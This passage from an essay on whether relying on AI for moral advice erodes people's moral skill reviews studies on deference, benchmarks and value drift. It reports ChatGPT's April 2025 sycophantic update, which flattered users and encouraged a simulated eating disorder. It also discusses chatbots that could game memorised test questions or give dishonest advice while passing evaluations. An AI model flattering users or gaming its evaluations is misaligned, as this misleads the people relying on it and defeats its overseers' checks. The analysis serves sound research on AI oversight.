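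Anthropic puts the severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the moderate ones at 1 in 210 and the mild ones at 1 in 70. Complete moral deference is therefore rare as a share of everything people do with Claude, but much of that is programming. In Anthropic's later sample, about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance. If all the moderate and severe cases came from those conversations, they would make up roughly one in twelve of them. This is only a rough estimate because the two samples differ.

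Users gave conversations rated moderate or severe more approval than average. Among conversations with user feedback, these ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers don't know why. They found no case in which a user clearly adopted a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

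For deskilling, the larger problem is that the study rated single conversations. If the nurse asks the chatbot a question, gets a sensible answer and goes to see the ward manager, that conversation would probably count as mild, or as nothing at all. Even if she did this every week for ten years, each conversation would still look unremarkable on its own, so the study's figures can't be used to work out how many people are losing practice.

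### When good behaviour makes good motives rarer

AI might also change a population's morals without changing anyone's mind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which this happens. The "moral AI" in the model acts for its user and can only cooperate, so it is quite unlike a chatbot that gives advice.

In the model, people meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns R. If both defect, each earns P. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator S, with T > R > P > S. Selfish people care only about these earnings and always defect if they can. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction, b, from mutual cooperation. This is large enough to make them want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same, but nobody can see which type their partner is.

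Ao and Wu use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3 as an illustration. With these values, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, they can't be that confident, so everyone defects and earns 1.

The moral AI solves this problem. A conditional cooperator who uses it is visibly bound to cooperate, so other conditional cooperators cooperate in return. With these numbers, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt it. But selfish people can see the commitment too, and they exploit it. Both groups are better off than before, but selfish people are further ahead, earning 2.12 on average while conditional cooperators earn 1.31.

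Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and with it the appeal of the moral AI, until nobody uses it. This happens when their share reaches

(P − S) / (R + b − S)

which is one-sixth here. Everyone then defects again, as they did at the start, but conditional cooperators now make up 17% of the population instead of 40%. Without the AI their share would have stayed at 40%, because both types earned the same.

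The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, so selfish people have no advantage. In other possible outcomes, the selfish do better.

Ao and Wu stress that no individual's morals erode in their model. Cooperative people become rarer because they earn less. The model shows that behaviour can improve with an AI's help while the motives behind it become less common, but it isn't evidence that moral skill fades. It also doesn't apply directly to the nurse's chatbot, because she is free to ignore its advice and so isn't committed to anything.

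### Navigation or speech

How fast moral skill would fade depends partly on whether it is more like finding your way or more like talking. People who follow satellite navigation everywhere may get worse at finding their own way. Žnidarič and colleagues cite reviews that link its use to weaker spatial memory, although they add that fears of widespread "digital dementia" are greatly overstated. Hardly anyone forgets how to talk, because daily life requires it all the time.

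People use much of their moral skill constantly, as they do speech. During a single shift, a nurse decides whether to interrupt a frightened patient, how frankly to answer his wife and whether to cover for a colleague who is late. She makes these judgments in seconds, and asking a chatbot about each one would be absurd. Even if she asks it every hard question, she gets far more practice at moral judgment in a day than most drivers get at reading maps in a year.

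The questions she does take to the chatbot are more like navigation. They are rare, they involve several considerations at once, and there is time to ask. Being tactful with patients may not prepare her to weigh a colleague's career against a risk to patients. If the drop in the colonoscopy study was a real loss of skill, it suggests that people can lose the skill a machine has taken over even if they stay in the same job and still do part of it unaided. But practice in small matters may sometimes carry over to large ones, since Hugh Thompson seems to have learned the moral skill he showed at My Lai far from any battle.

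People who rely on chatbots would therefore probably keep noticing and responding to everyday moral problems, but become less able to work through hard cases, especially if they read only the verdicts. A young nurse who had always had a chatbot might never develop that ability. This is an inference from other skills, and a year-long trial, which has not yet been done, could show that it is wrong.

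It also assumes that people don't use AI for small decisions. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who had Claude write their messages to partners and relatives, asked it what to say next and sent its words almost unchanged. For them, AI had taken over part of ordinary conversation, where most moral practice happens.

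## Can anyone tell that moral advice is reliable without moral skill of their own?

Someone who has forgotten long division can still check a calculator. If it shows that 391 divided by 17 is 23, she can multiply 23 by 17 and see whether she gets 391. If she has forgotten multiplication too, she can lay out 23 rows of 17 coins and count them. Mathematicians can also prove that a method of division always works. None of these checks uses long division, which is a large part of why people can safely lose that skill.

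The view that losing moral skill is harmless assumes that the AI advisor is reliable, so its defenders have to explain how people could know this. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse to report her colleague. She can check the facts it relied on, such as how many doses are missing. But to check the verdict, she has to judge what she should do given those facts, which takes the moral skill that the chatbot replaced.

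### The credentials problem

Non-experts need moral advice but can't tell whether it is correct, so they can't tell who the experts are. Experts can recognize good advice, but they don't need it. Philosophers who write about human moral experts call this the credentials problem.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath says she thinks that moral experts could exist but are hard to identify. People who know no meteorology can find out which of two weather apps is better by going outside, and customers who can't make shoes can still tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and last. But when the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about what someone should do, people have no similar test. They have to compare the two answers with their own moral judgment, which McGrath says isn't really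 an independent check. Pierson added that people with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisors who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide.

McGrath thinks moral advice differs from advice in other fields only in degree, because events do provide some moral feedback. Social unrest, for example, is evidence that a society is unjust. The nurse gets much less feedback on a single decision. If she leaves the forty-minute delay out of the incident report, the family may never hear of it, and nobody will complain.

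Formal qualifications don't help much in identifying reliable moral advisers either. Singer once proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that any attentive student in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet all five conditions and still disagree with one another, so some of them must be wrong. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that experts can't properly counsel non-experts without knowing moral theory. Even if that is true, a chatbot that can explain every major theory has met only one requirement for moral expertise.

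McGrath suggests looking at past disagreements. If two people have often disagreed about moral questions, and one has usually come round to the other's view after further thought, she has some reason to think the other is right about whatever they disagree on now. The nurse could judge her chatbot this way, provided further thought could also have led her to reject its advice. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues are discouraging, because participants moved towards the AI's recommendation about as much when it came without good reasons as when it came with them. If the nurse would come round whether or not the advice was well supported, her agreement shows only that the chatbot is persuasive.

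### Howell's replies

Howell considers the credentials problem in his paper on Google Morals and doesn't think it makes moral experts uniquely hard to trust. He was writing about people with ordinary moral abilities, so his replies may not work for people who have lost theirs.

His most direct reply is that people can test an advisor where they are competent and then trust it elsewhere. The nurse may know a great deal about honesty with patients but very little about how to allocate scarce intensive-care beds. If the chatbot has answered fifty questions about honesty well, she has some reason to trust its advice about the beds. This avoids the credentials problem, because she can test the advisor and still need it. But an advisor's good advice in one area is only modest evidence that its advice is good in another. Claude, for instance, flattered people far more often when they asked about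 spirituality than it did in general.

The reply also requires the nurse to be competent somewhere, and a simple model shows what happens as her competence fades. Suppose an examiner marks an advisor's yes-or-no answers by comparing them with her own. The advisor is right with probability a and the examiner with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on this share of the questions:

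a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

An examiner who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 95% accurate advisor on 86% of questions, and with an 80% accurate one on 74%. A few dozen questions will often be enough to tell them apart. If she is right only 60% of the time, she will agree with them on 59% and 56% of questions, and will need about 25 times as many questions to tell them apart equally well. If she is guessing, she will agree with each of them half the time, so she can't tell them apart however many questions she asks.

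The problem is worse if the person checking the advice tends to make the same errors as the advisor. A nurse who has taken her moral views from a chatbot for ten years will agree with nearly everything it says, whether it is right 95% or 80% of the time. The chatbot would then seem more accurate to her as she became less able to judge it.

Howell also replies that people can take others' word that an expert is reliable. Most of us trust scientists because they work at respected institutions or publish in good journals, and we rely on others to know which ones are good. At the highest levels of a science, only a few people may be able to assess one another's work, and everyone else defers to them without worry. The nurse could likewise trust a chatbot because a panel of ethicists had approved it.

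This reply works even if she and nearly everyone else have lost their moral skill, as long as the panel members keep theirs. If they had also stopped judging for themselves, each person would be trusting someone else and nobody would have assessed the advice. Science has a further safeguard, since people who can't follow the physics can still see whether the aeroplane flies.

Lastly, Howell replies that people don't usually need proof that a source is reliable before they can learn from it. If they did, they would first need proof that the source of that proof was reliable, and so on without end. Someone who asks a stranger the way to the station normally believes the answer unless there is an obvious reason not to. The nurse may therefore be entitled to believe her chatbot even if nobody has tested it.

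But a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to the station notices if the stranger is drunk, or if there is no station at the end of the road. With moral advice, often the only warning is that the advice seems wrong, and it may never seem wrong to a nurse without moral skill. Her trust might be as reasonable as anyone's and still continue unchanged after the advice had become unreliable.

She could still test the advisor on some moral questions. Howell points out that almost everyone agrees on some of them, such as whether it is acceptable to torture people for fun. Even someone with little moral skill could reject an advisor that got those wrong. But correct answers to those questions are little evidence of how an advisor would handle a case involving a colleague's career and a ward full of patients.

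### Whether human judgment sets the standard

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on human oversight at Google DeepMind, think people are "definitionally" more accurate than AI about whether an AI is aligned with human values. They reason that a value isn't a human value unless people hold it, so an AI's action doesn't fit human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They accept that tired, rushed or badly informed people misjudge their own values, but conclude that AI developers will always need some human input to confirm that a system is aligned.

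If they are right, moral deskilling could damage the standard as well as people's ability to apply it. The best conditions presumably include being able to notice and weigh what matters. If everyone loses that ability, nobody can say what people would endorse under those conditions. Developers might then settle for whatever people do endorse, and an AI could look aligned because it had changed people's minds. For example, a nurse who has learned from her chatbot that families needn't hear about delays will approve of the toned-down report.

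A commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes reject their own answers on reflection, and might even prefer an AI's way of deciding. The commenter also expected AI to become so good at predicting what a human committee would say that the committee wouldn't have to meet. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. That seems right, but if the AI predicts what experienced, thoughtful people would decide, a committee of inexperienced people can't show that it is mistaken.

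Moral realists, who think moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, have the more basic objection that human approval shows what people value, which may be wrong. The doctors who operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic approved of what they were doing. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that some philosophers who reject realism, including Korsgaard, also hold that the answers to moral questions don't depend on whom you ask, so they could make the same objection.

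Realists still have to explain how anyone could tell that an AI had found the moral truth. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% or so chance that an AI could, in principle, answer the major moral questions correctly. One of the essay's methods relies on people's ability to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and the best of those AIs would grade the next generation. The philosophers wouldn't have to be as good as the AIs, but they would have to be good enough to grade the first ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

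The other method, from the researcher Carl Shulman, would require far less moral skill. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers the moral questions. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that moral truth may depend on having the right intuitions, and good forecasts wouldn't show whether an AI had them. An AI could also do well on these tests and still give dishonest moral advice.

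### Comparisons with a newspaper ethicist

Researchers who test AI moral advice mostly compare it with human judgments. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes two studies that compared AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in that newspaper. In one, university students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online rated the value of advice from Appiah and from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers found no significant difference. In the other, 900 people recruited online rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

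These results concern older models, and newer ones may well do better. The larger problem is that the studies measured how good the advice seemed to the raters, and people with no moral skill could give such ratings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone who reads quickly may fail to appreciate an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the GPT-4 study, agreed that it is hard to separate the appeal of a chatbot's moral advice from the way it is delivered.

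Someone who seems expert may not give useful advice, even about a word game. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments in which players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers. The article also cites a 2023 study in which chatbots gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory moral advice when the wording of the question changed. People can check advice for consistency without moral skill, since anyone can see that two contradictory answers to the same question can't both be right.

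Flattery makes approval an even worse measure, because people may most like the advice that spares them criticism. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests that people want more than agreement. Participants saw three AI advisors respond to everyday dilemmas and chose which one they would rather ask. The most popular advisor, which received 40% of the choices, reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. This is mildly encouraging, but it also means that an advisor can win people over by appealing to their values and then recommend something that seems to conflict with them. The choices can't show which advice was better, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree.

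### Scores on philosophers' checklists

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding standard. Professional philosophers wrote a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing what a good answer should include. An AI judge decides whether a model's answer meets each item.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) rescored answers from 13 models on MoReBench's 500 public dilemmas. The models had scored between 63% and 75%, which Zhu and Lazar thought was unfairly low. Under MoReBench's instructions, each scoring item should be something most good answers would include, but many items were much more specific. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the overly specific ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This changed 44% of the 11,450 items, and the same answers then scored between 84% and 92%.

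| Model | Score on the philosophers' checklists | Score after AI models rewrote the checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 70% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 84% |
| Average of all 13 | 71% | 89% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models being scored, but their scores rose about as much as the other models', so they don't seem to have favoured themselves. Still, the average score rose by 18 points without any change in the advice, and someone has to use moral skill to decide which checklist is the better test. For the missing painkillers, a philosopher might require an answer to mention that patients could be in pain tonight, while a more general item might require only that it consider patients' welfare. The general item is fairer to good answers that use different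 reasoning, but vague advice would also satisfy it.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own checklists, and those from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, the models' checklists contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers'. Many of the models' unmatched points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not count as moral considerations.

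This is good evidence that current models can list most of what a philosopher would think relevant, which would help a nurse who had overlooked something. It is weaker evidence that their advice is right. Zhu and Lazar say that the checklists can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. Nobody has scored people on the same task, so 60% could be better or worse than a human's score. And if a small model can outscore Claude Sonnet 4, the checklists may not distinguish better advisors from worse ones very well.

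### Testing without marking the answers

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test models without deciding whether each answer is correct. The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added material that shouldn't matter, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat, and asked again. A model that picks out what matters should give much the same list both times.

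The researchers scored the lists' similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content mostly stayed the same.

A test like this could reveal that the nurse's chatbot is easily distracted, and a hospital could run it without anyone marking the answers. But a model that gave the same bland list for every case would pass perfectly, and Kilov and colleagues say that the method can't establish correctness. The method also still relied on some moral judgment, since two experts checked a sample of the altered cases to confirm that the added details were morally irrelevant. A model could also give the same list each time but change its advice. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which emotional distractions shifted models' moral judgments by more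 than 30%.

Kilov and colleagues also warn that human answers are becoming harder to collect. Estimates suggest that 30% to 90% of online survey responses may be compromised, and in one study, up to 45% of submissions were produced with AI. Researchers who use such surveys as the human standard are partly comparing AI with AI. They would have a similar problem with honest participants who had taken their moral views from a chatbot, and no check for fake responses would catch it.

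In 2026, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence, the ability to give good moral answers for good reasons. According to UAB, where one member of the team works, the researchers think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. A chatbot that only imitates could answer well about stolen painkillers, which people have often written about, and fail on a question nobody has asked before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more difficulties. Moral judgment depends on many considerations that affect one another, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks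 instead of one steady one.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise complain that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgments. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, they define moral competence in different ways and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. Better tests would probably also need more skilled examiners, because telling a good reason from a convincing imitation is harder than comparing two verdicts.

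### When the certificate gets old

Suppose the nurse's chatbot passes all of these tests in 2027, and a panel of excellent judges certifies it. The certificate applies only to the version they tested, so the hospital needs a new certificate when the maker updates the chatbot. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of the old version's answers can guarantee how the new version will behave. The same limit applies to the tests that Bentham's Bulldog wants before people hand decisions over to AI.

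The hospital could keep the old questions and the panel's answers. A clerk with no moral skill could then compare each new version's answers with the panel's, and would notice if the chatbot began to get thirty questions wrong that it used to get right. This would be easy and well worth doing, but the questions might end up in the chatbot's training data, and it could then give the approved answers even if it advised people badly. The questions also wouldn't cover problems that nobody had thought of in 2027. And the panel's mistakes would stay in the answer key. If senior surgeons had written the key in 1975, the clerk would have marked an AI wrong for saying that newborns need anaesthetic.

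So the hospital would need people who could write new questions and correct old answers. The first panel's members would have learned to judge before the chatbot arrived, but their successors might have relied on it since school. If it takes ten years of practice to become a good examiner and the last member of the panel retires in 2040, the hospital can't replace the panel before 2050 unless someone started practising before 2040. The chatbot may have been updated dozens of times by then.

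## Would people with intact moral judgment notice that an AI's values had changed?

A hospital can't convene a panel of examiners after every update, so between tests it depends on its nurses to notice when the chatbot's advice has gone wrong. The reserve view assumes that nurses who have kept their moral skill will catch faults that others would miss, such as leaving the forty-minute delay out of the incident report.

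The closest experiments are mostly about arithmetic, film trivia and logic puzzles, where it is easier to agree on when the machine is wrong than it is with moral questions.

### A calculator that gets sums wrong

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave American university students mathematics problems and an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to a few of them. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. The researchers counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they re-entered a sum or replaced the calculator's answer with the right one.

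In the first study, the rigged calculator added 15% to two answers. One problem was to work out how old someone born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it for this problem, 20 became suspicious. On the other problem, a harder division, 8 of 109 did. When the researchers asked for comments at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said they had suspected it.

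The researchers then made the errors much bigger. In the second study, the calculator more than doubled the same two answers and also gave two impossible ones. The third study was the same, except that the best-scoring students could win a $5 gift card.

| Problem | Right answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious users, no prize | Suspicious users, prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of someone born in 1942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
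| 6,766 divided by 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

In all three studies, students who did better on a 28-question numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious of the calculator. In the first study, each extra point raised the odds of suspicion by about a fifth. Students who could win a gift card scored higher on the test but were no more suspicious.

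This supports the reserve view fairly well. Skill helped people notice errors, while a small chance of winning $5 didn't, though that is a weak incentive to try harder. But even with errors this large, many students accepted the calculator's answer.

The second study also varied how the problem was presented. Half the students had to subtract 1,942 from 1,994, while the other half had to work out their grandmother's age. The story raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold, presumably because 114 stands out more as a grandmother's age than as a bare number. The nurse has this advantage too, since her questions concern a real patient and family. Unfortunately, a report that leaves out forty minutes would probably still look plausible, as a wrong answer of 60 would for the grandmother's age.

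### When the wrong answer comes from an AI

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can give arguments for its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which answered some puzzles correctly and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

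People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong, so some of the people it misled would have found the right answer without it. People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it about four times in five. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

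Here too, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the rest. Because they received both the money and the feedback, it isn't clear which helped.

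In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

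Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people consulted the AI somewhat less, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive and no AI. The results were similar whether people asked for the AI's answer or it appeared on the screen automatically.

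When a nurse asks a chatbot for moral advice, losing her doubt may matter more than getting wrong answers. If she is unsure whether to tell a family about a delay, she might ask a colleague, who might tell her that she should. If the chatbot's answer removes her doubt, she has no reason to ask, and her moral skill and her colleague's go unused.

These results might not apply to the nurse, who may have much firmer convictions about honesty with families than most people have about the colour of a football shirt.

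### How a good record affects vigilance

In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 203 students discussed five questions, mostly about science and probability, with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with the others. In the fifth, it argued with every student against an answer they had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer. The table shows the share of students the chatbot persuaded to abandon it.

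| | Chatbot right in the first four | Chatbot wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the right answer | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became wary of a chatbot that had been wrong. Those who never learned them were no warier after four wrong answers than after four right ones (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance).

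The 67% is the most troubling figure for the reserve view because those students, like the nurse in the eleventh year, had seen the chatbot be right every time. When it was then wrong about something they knew, two-thirds of them deferred to it.

The students' existing knowledge partly protected them. In the earlier disagreements, students who never learned the right answers accepted the chatbot's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They often rejected a bad answer, but this didn't make them more careful with the next one. A skilled nurse might similarly put the forty minutes back into the report, think no more about it, and follow the chatbot's advice the next day.

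Moral questions are usually closer to the bottom row of the table, since the nurse rarely finds out for certain whether the advice was right. That makes it harder for her to learn that a chatbot has become unreliable, but it may also stop her from trusting a good one as much as the students in the top row did.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In at least one well-documented case, a deployed AI's conduct changed for the worse without anyone intending it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models ChatGPT then ran on. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people noticeably more, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who pretended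 to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked like an improvement. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured it. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because the users had liked it,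 and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on a Friday. Users complained, and by Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Willison (2025), who writes about AI, noted on April 30 that several journalists had already been in touch about the story.

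This strongly supports the reserve view in one respect. The people who noticed the problem before launch did so by judgment, after the company's measurements had missed it, and they had long practice in judging how the model should behave. But they couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and the decision-makers gave more weight to the measurements.

We can learn less from the case about the moral skill of ordinary users. Those who tried the update early seemed to like it, and complaints became impossible to ignore only after the full launch. This may be partly because people recognize flattery more easily when it is aimed at somebody else. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. If flattery works this way, this sort of drift is partly hidden, because the change that makes the advice worse also makes people less inclined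 to object to it.

### Sudden, subtle and slow changes

The GPT-4o update was about as easy to notice as such a change could be. It was large, it arrived within two days, and many people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI's tests still missed it. A list of known incidents can't show how often people miss smaller or slower changes, because it contains only changes that somebody noticed.

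A change can be sudden but too subtle to show up in any single answer. Suppose the nurse's chatbot used to recommend telling families about a mistake in 90% of cases, and after an update it does so in 80%. When it advises against telling them, it gives a respectable reason, such as that the mistake did no harm. If she asks about one such case a month, she will need about 36 cases, or three years, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the drop. More moral skill would help her only if she could see that some of those respectable reasons were bad. A hundred nurses would see 36 cases in about eleven days, but somebody would have to combine their cases.

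If the chatbot's values change slowly, it may end up giving advice that would have shocked the nurse ten years earlier, but she will never see a large difference if she compares each month's advice only with the previous month's. To notice the change, she has to compare the advice with a standard of her own that has stayed the same.

A simple model shows what happens if her standard moves too. Suppose the chatbot's values move by s units a month, and each month the nurse closes a share k of the gap between its values and hers, because its advice gradually comes to seem normal. After n months, the gap she sees is

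s × (1 − (1 − k)^n) / k

The gap never grows larger than s / k. If s / k is below the smallest gap she would notice, she will never notice the drift, however far it goes. To use made-up numbers, suppose the chatbot moves 1 unit a month and she notices any gap of more than 15 units.

| Share of the gap she closes each month | Largest gap she could ever see | When she notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | In the 16th month |
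| 5% | 20 | In the 28th month |
| 10% | 10 | Never |

In the last row, the chatbot has moved 60 units after five years, and the nurse has moved 51 units with it. If the chatbot had moved all 60 units in one update, she would have seen the whole gap at once.

Moral skill can help in two ways in this model. It might lower her threshold, so that she notices a gap of 8 instead of 15. In the last row, she would then notice after all, in the 16th month. It might also make her standard harder to move. Whether it does has to be tested on people, and the closest evidence comes from experiments in which chatbots change what people think is right.

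### Checkers who drift with the advisor

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from whatever would do the most good overall. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, judging each one again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without a chatbot.

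The researchers needed to measure two leanings separately, since someone can care a great deal about both rules and consequences. Half the dilemmas described a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and the other half described a similar act that wouldn't be worth it. The standard method, called process dissociation, works as follows:

- The leaning towards consequences, U, is the share of the not-worthwhile harms that a person rejects, minus the share of the worthwhile harms that he rejects.
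- The leaning towards rules, D, is the share of the worthwhile harms that he rejects, divided by 1 − U.

If someone rejects 90% of harms that aren't worthwhile and 40% of harms that are, their U is 0.5 and their D is 0.8.

People who talked to the rule-based chatbot moved towards rules, and people who talked to the other one moved towards consequences. Much of the difference remained two weeks later. The gap between the groups in leaning towards rules fell from 0.90 standard deviations just after the discussions to 0.53, and the gap in leaning towards consequences fell from 0.98 to 0.73.

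The effect also seems to have spread to questions nobody had discussed with the chatbot. In a second study, 274 Americans went through the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or with none, then gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and physician-assisted dying. Lyu and colleagues found that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, which in turn made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. The other chatbot had no such effect on people's views of the policies.

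For the nurse, this means k is probably above zero. One round of discussions moved people's standards measurably, and she has been consulting her chatbot for ten years. If its values drift, hers may follow, and then she will judge its advice by a standard it helped to set. More nurses wouldn't help if they all used the same chatbot, because it would have shifted their standards in the same direction and they would no longer be an independent check on it.

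However, the study is some way from showing that skilled people would drift along with an AI:

- The researchers didn't test whether some people are harder to move than others, so the results can't show whether moral skill protects anyone.
- Both chatbots argued consistently for a moral theory that many thoughtful people hold. Moving towards such a theory after 20 discussions isn't a mistake, and people might resist a chatbot that argued for something worse.
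- The chatbots' values were fixed from the start. Nobody tested what happens when an advisor's values move gradually over many months.
- The first study had no group without a chatbot, and people judged the same 20 dilemmas three times, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The second study had such a group but no follow-up.

Moral skill could make people either harder or easier for an AI to persuade. A nurse with well-considered views can better answer a bad argument. But she may also be more willing than most people to change her mind when an argument seems good, and a capable chatbot can make a good case for almost anything. The military cadets who took a robot's advice soon went back to their own view, which shows that convictions can be sturdy, at least after a short encounter.

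### From noticing to reporting

Moral skill is therefore only one of several things people need to discover that a chatbot's values have changed.

The nurse first has to pay enough attention to form her own view. This is easiest before she reads the chatbot's answer, while she can still tell what she would have thought without it. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be too tired to do this, even if her moral judgment is good.

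She also has to suspect the right cause. If she notices that the delay is missing, she may well think the AI just made a mistake. Jones and colleagues asked students about a chatbot that had been told to argue for wrong answers and had been wrong every time. The students could tell that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to argue for wrong answers. The difference matters because a mistake only needs to be corrected, while a change in values casts doubt on all of the chatbot's other advice.

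Suspicion doesn't necessarily change what people do, either. The students who caught the rigged calculator in an error used it just as often on later problems.

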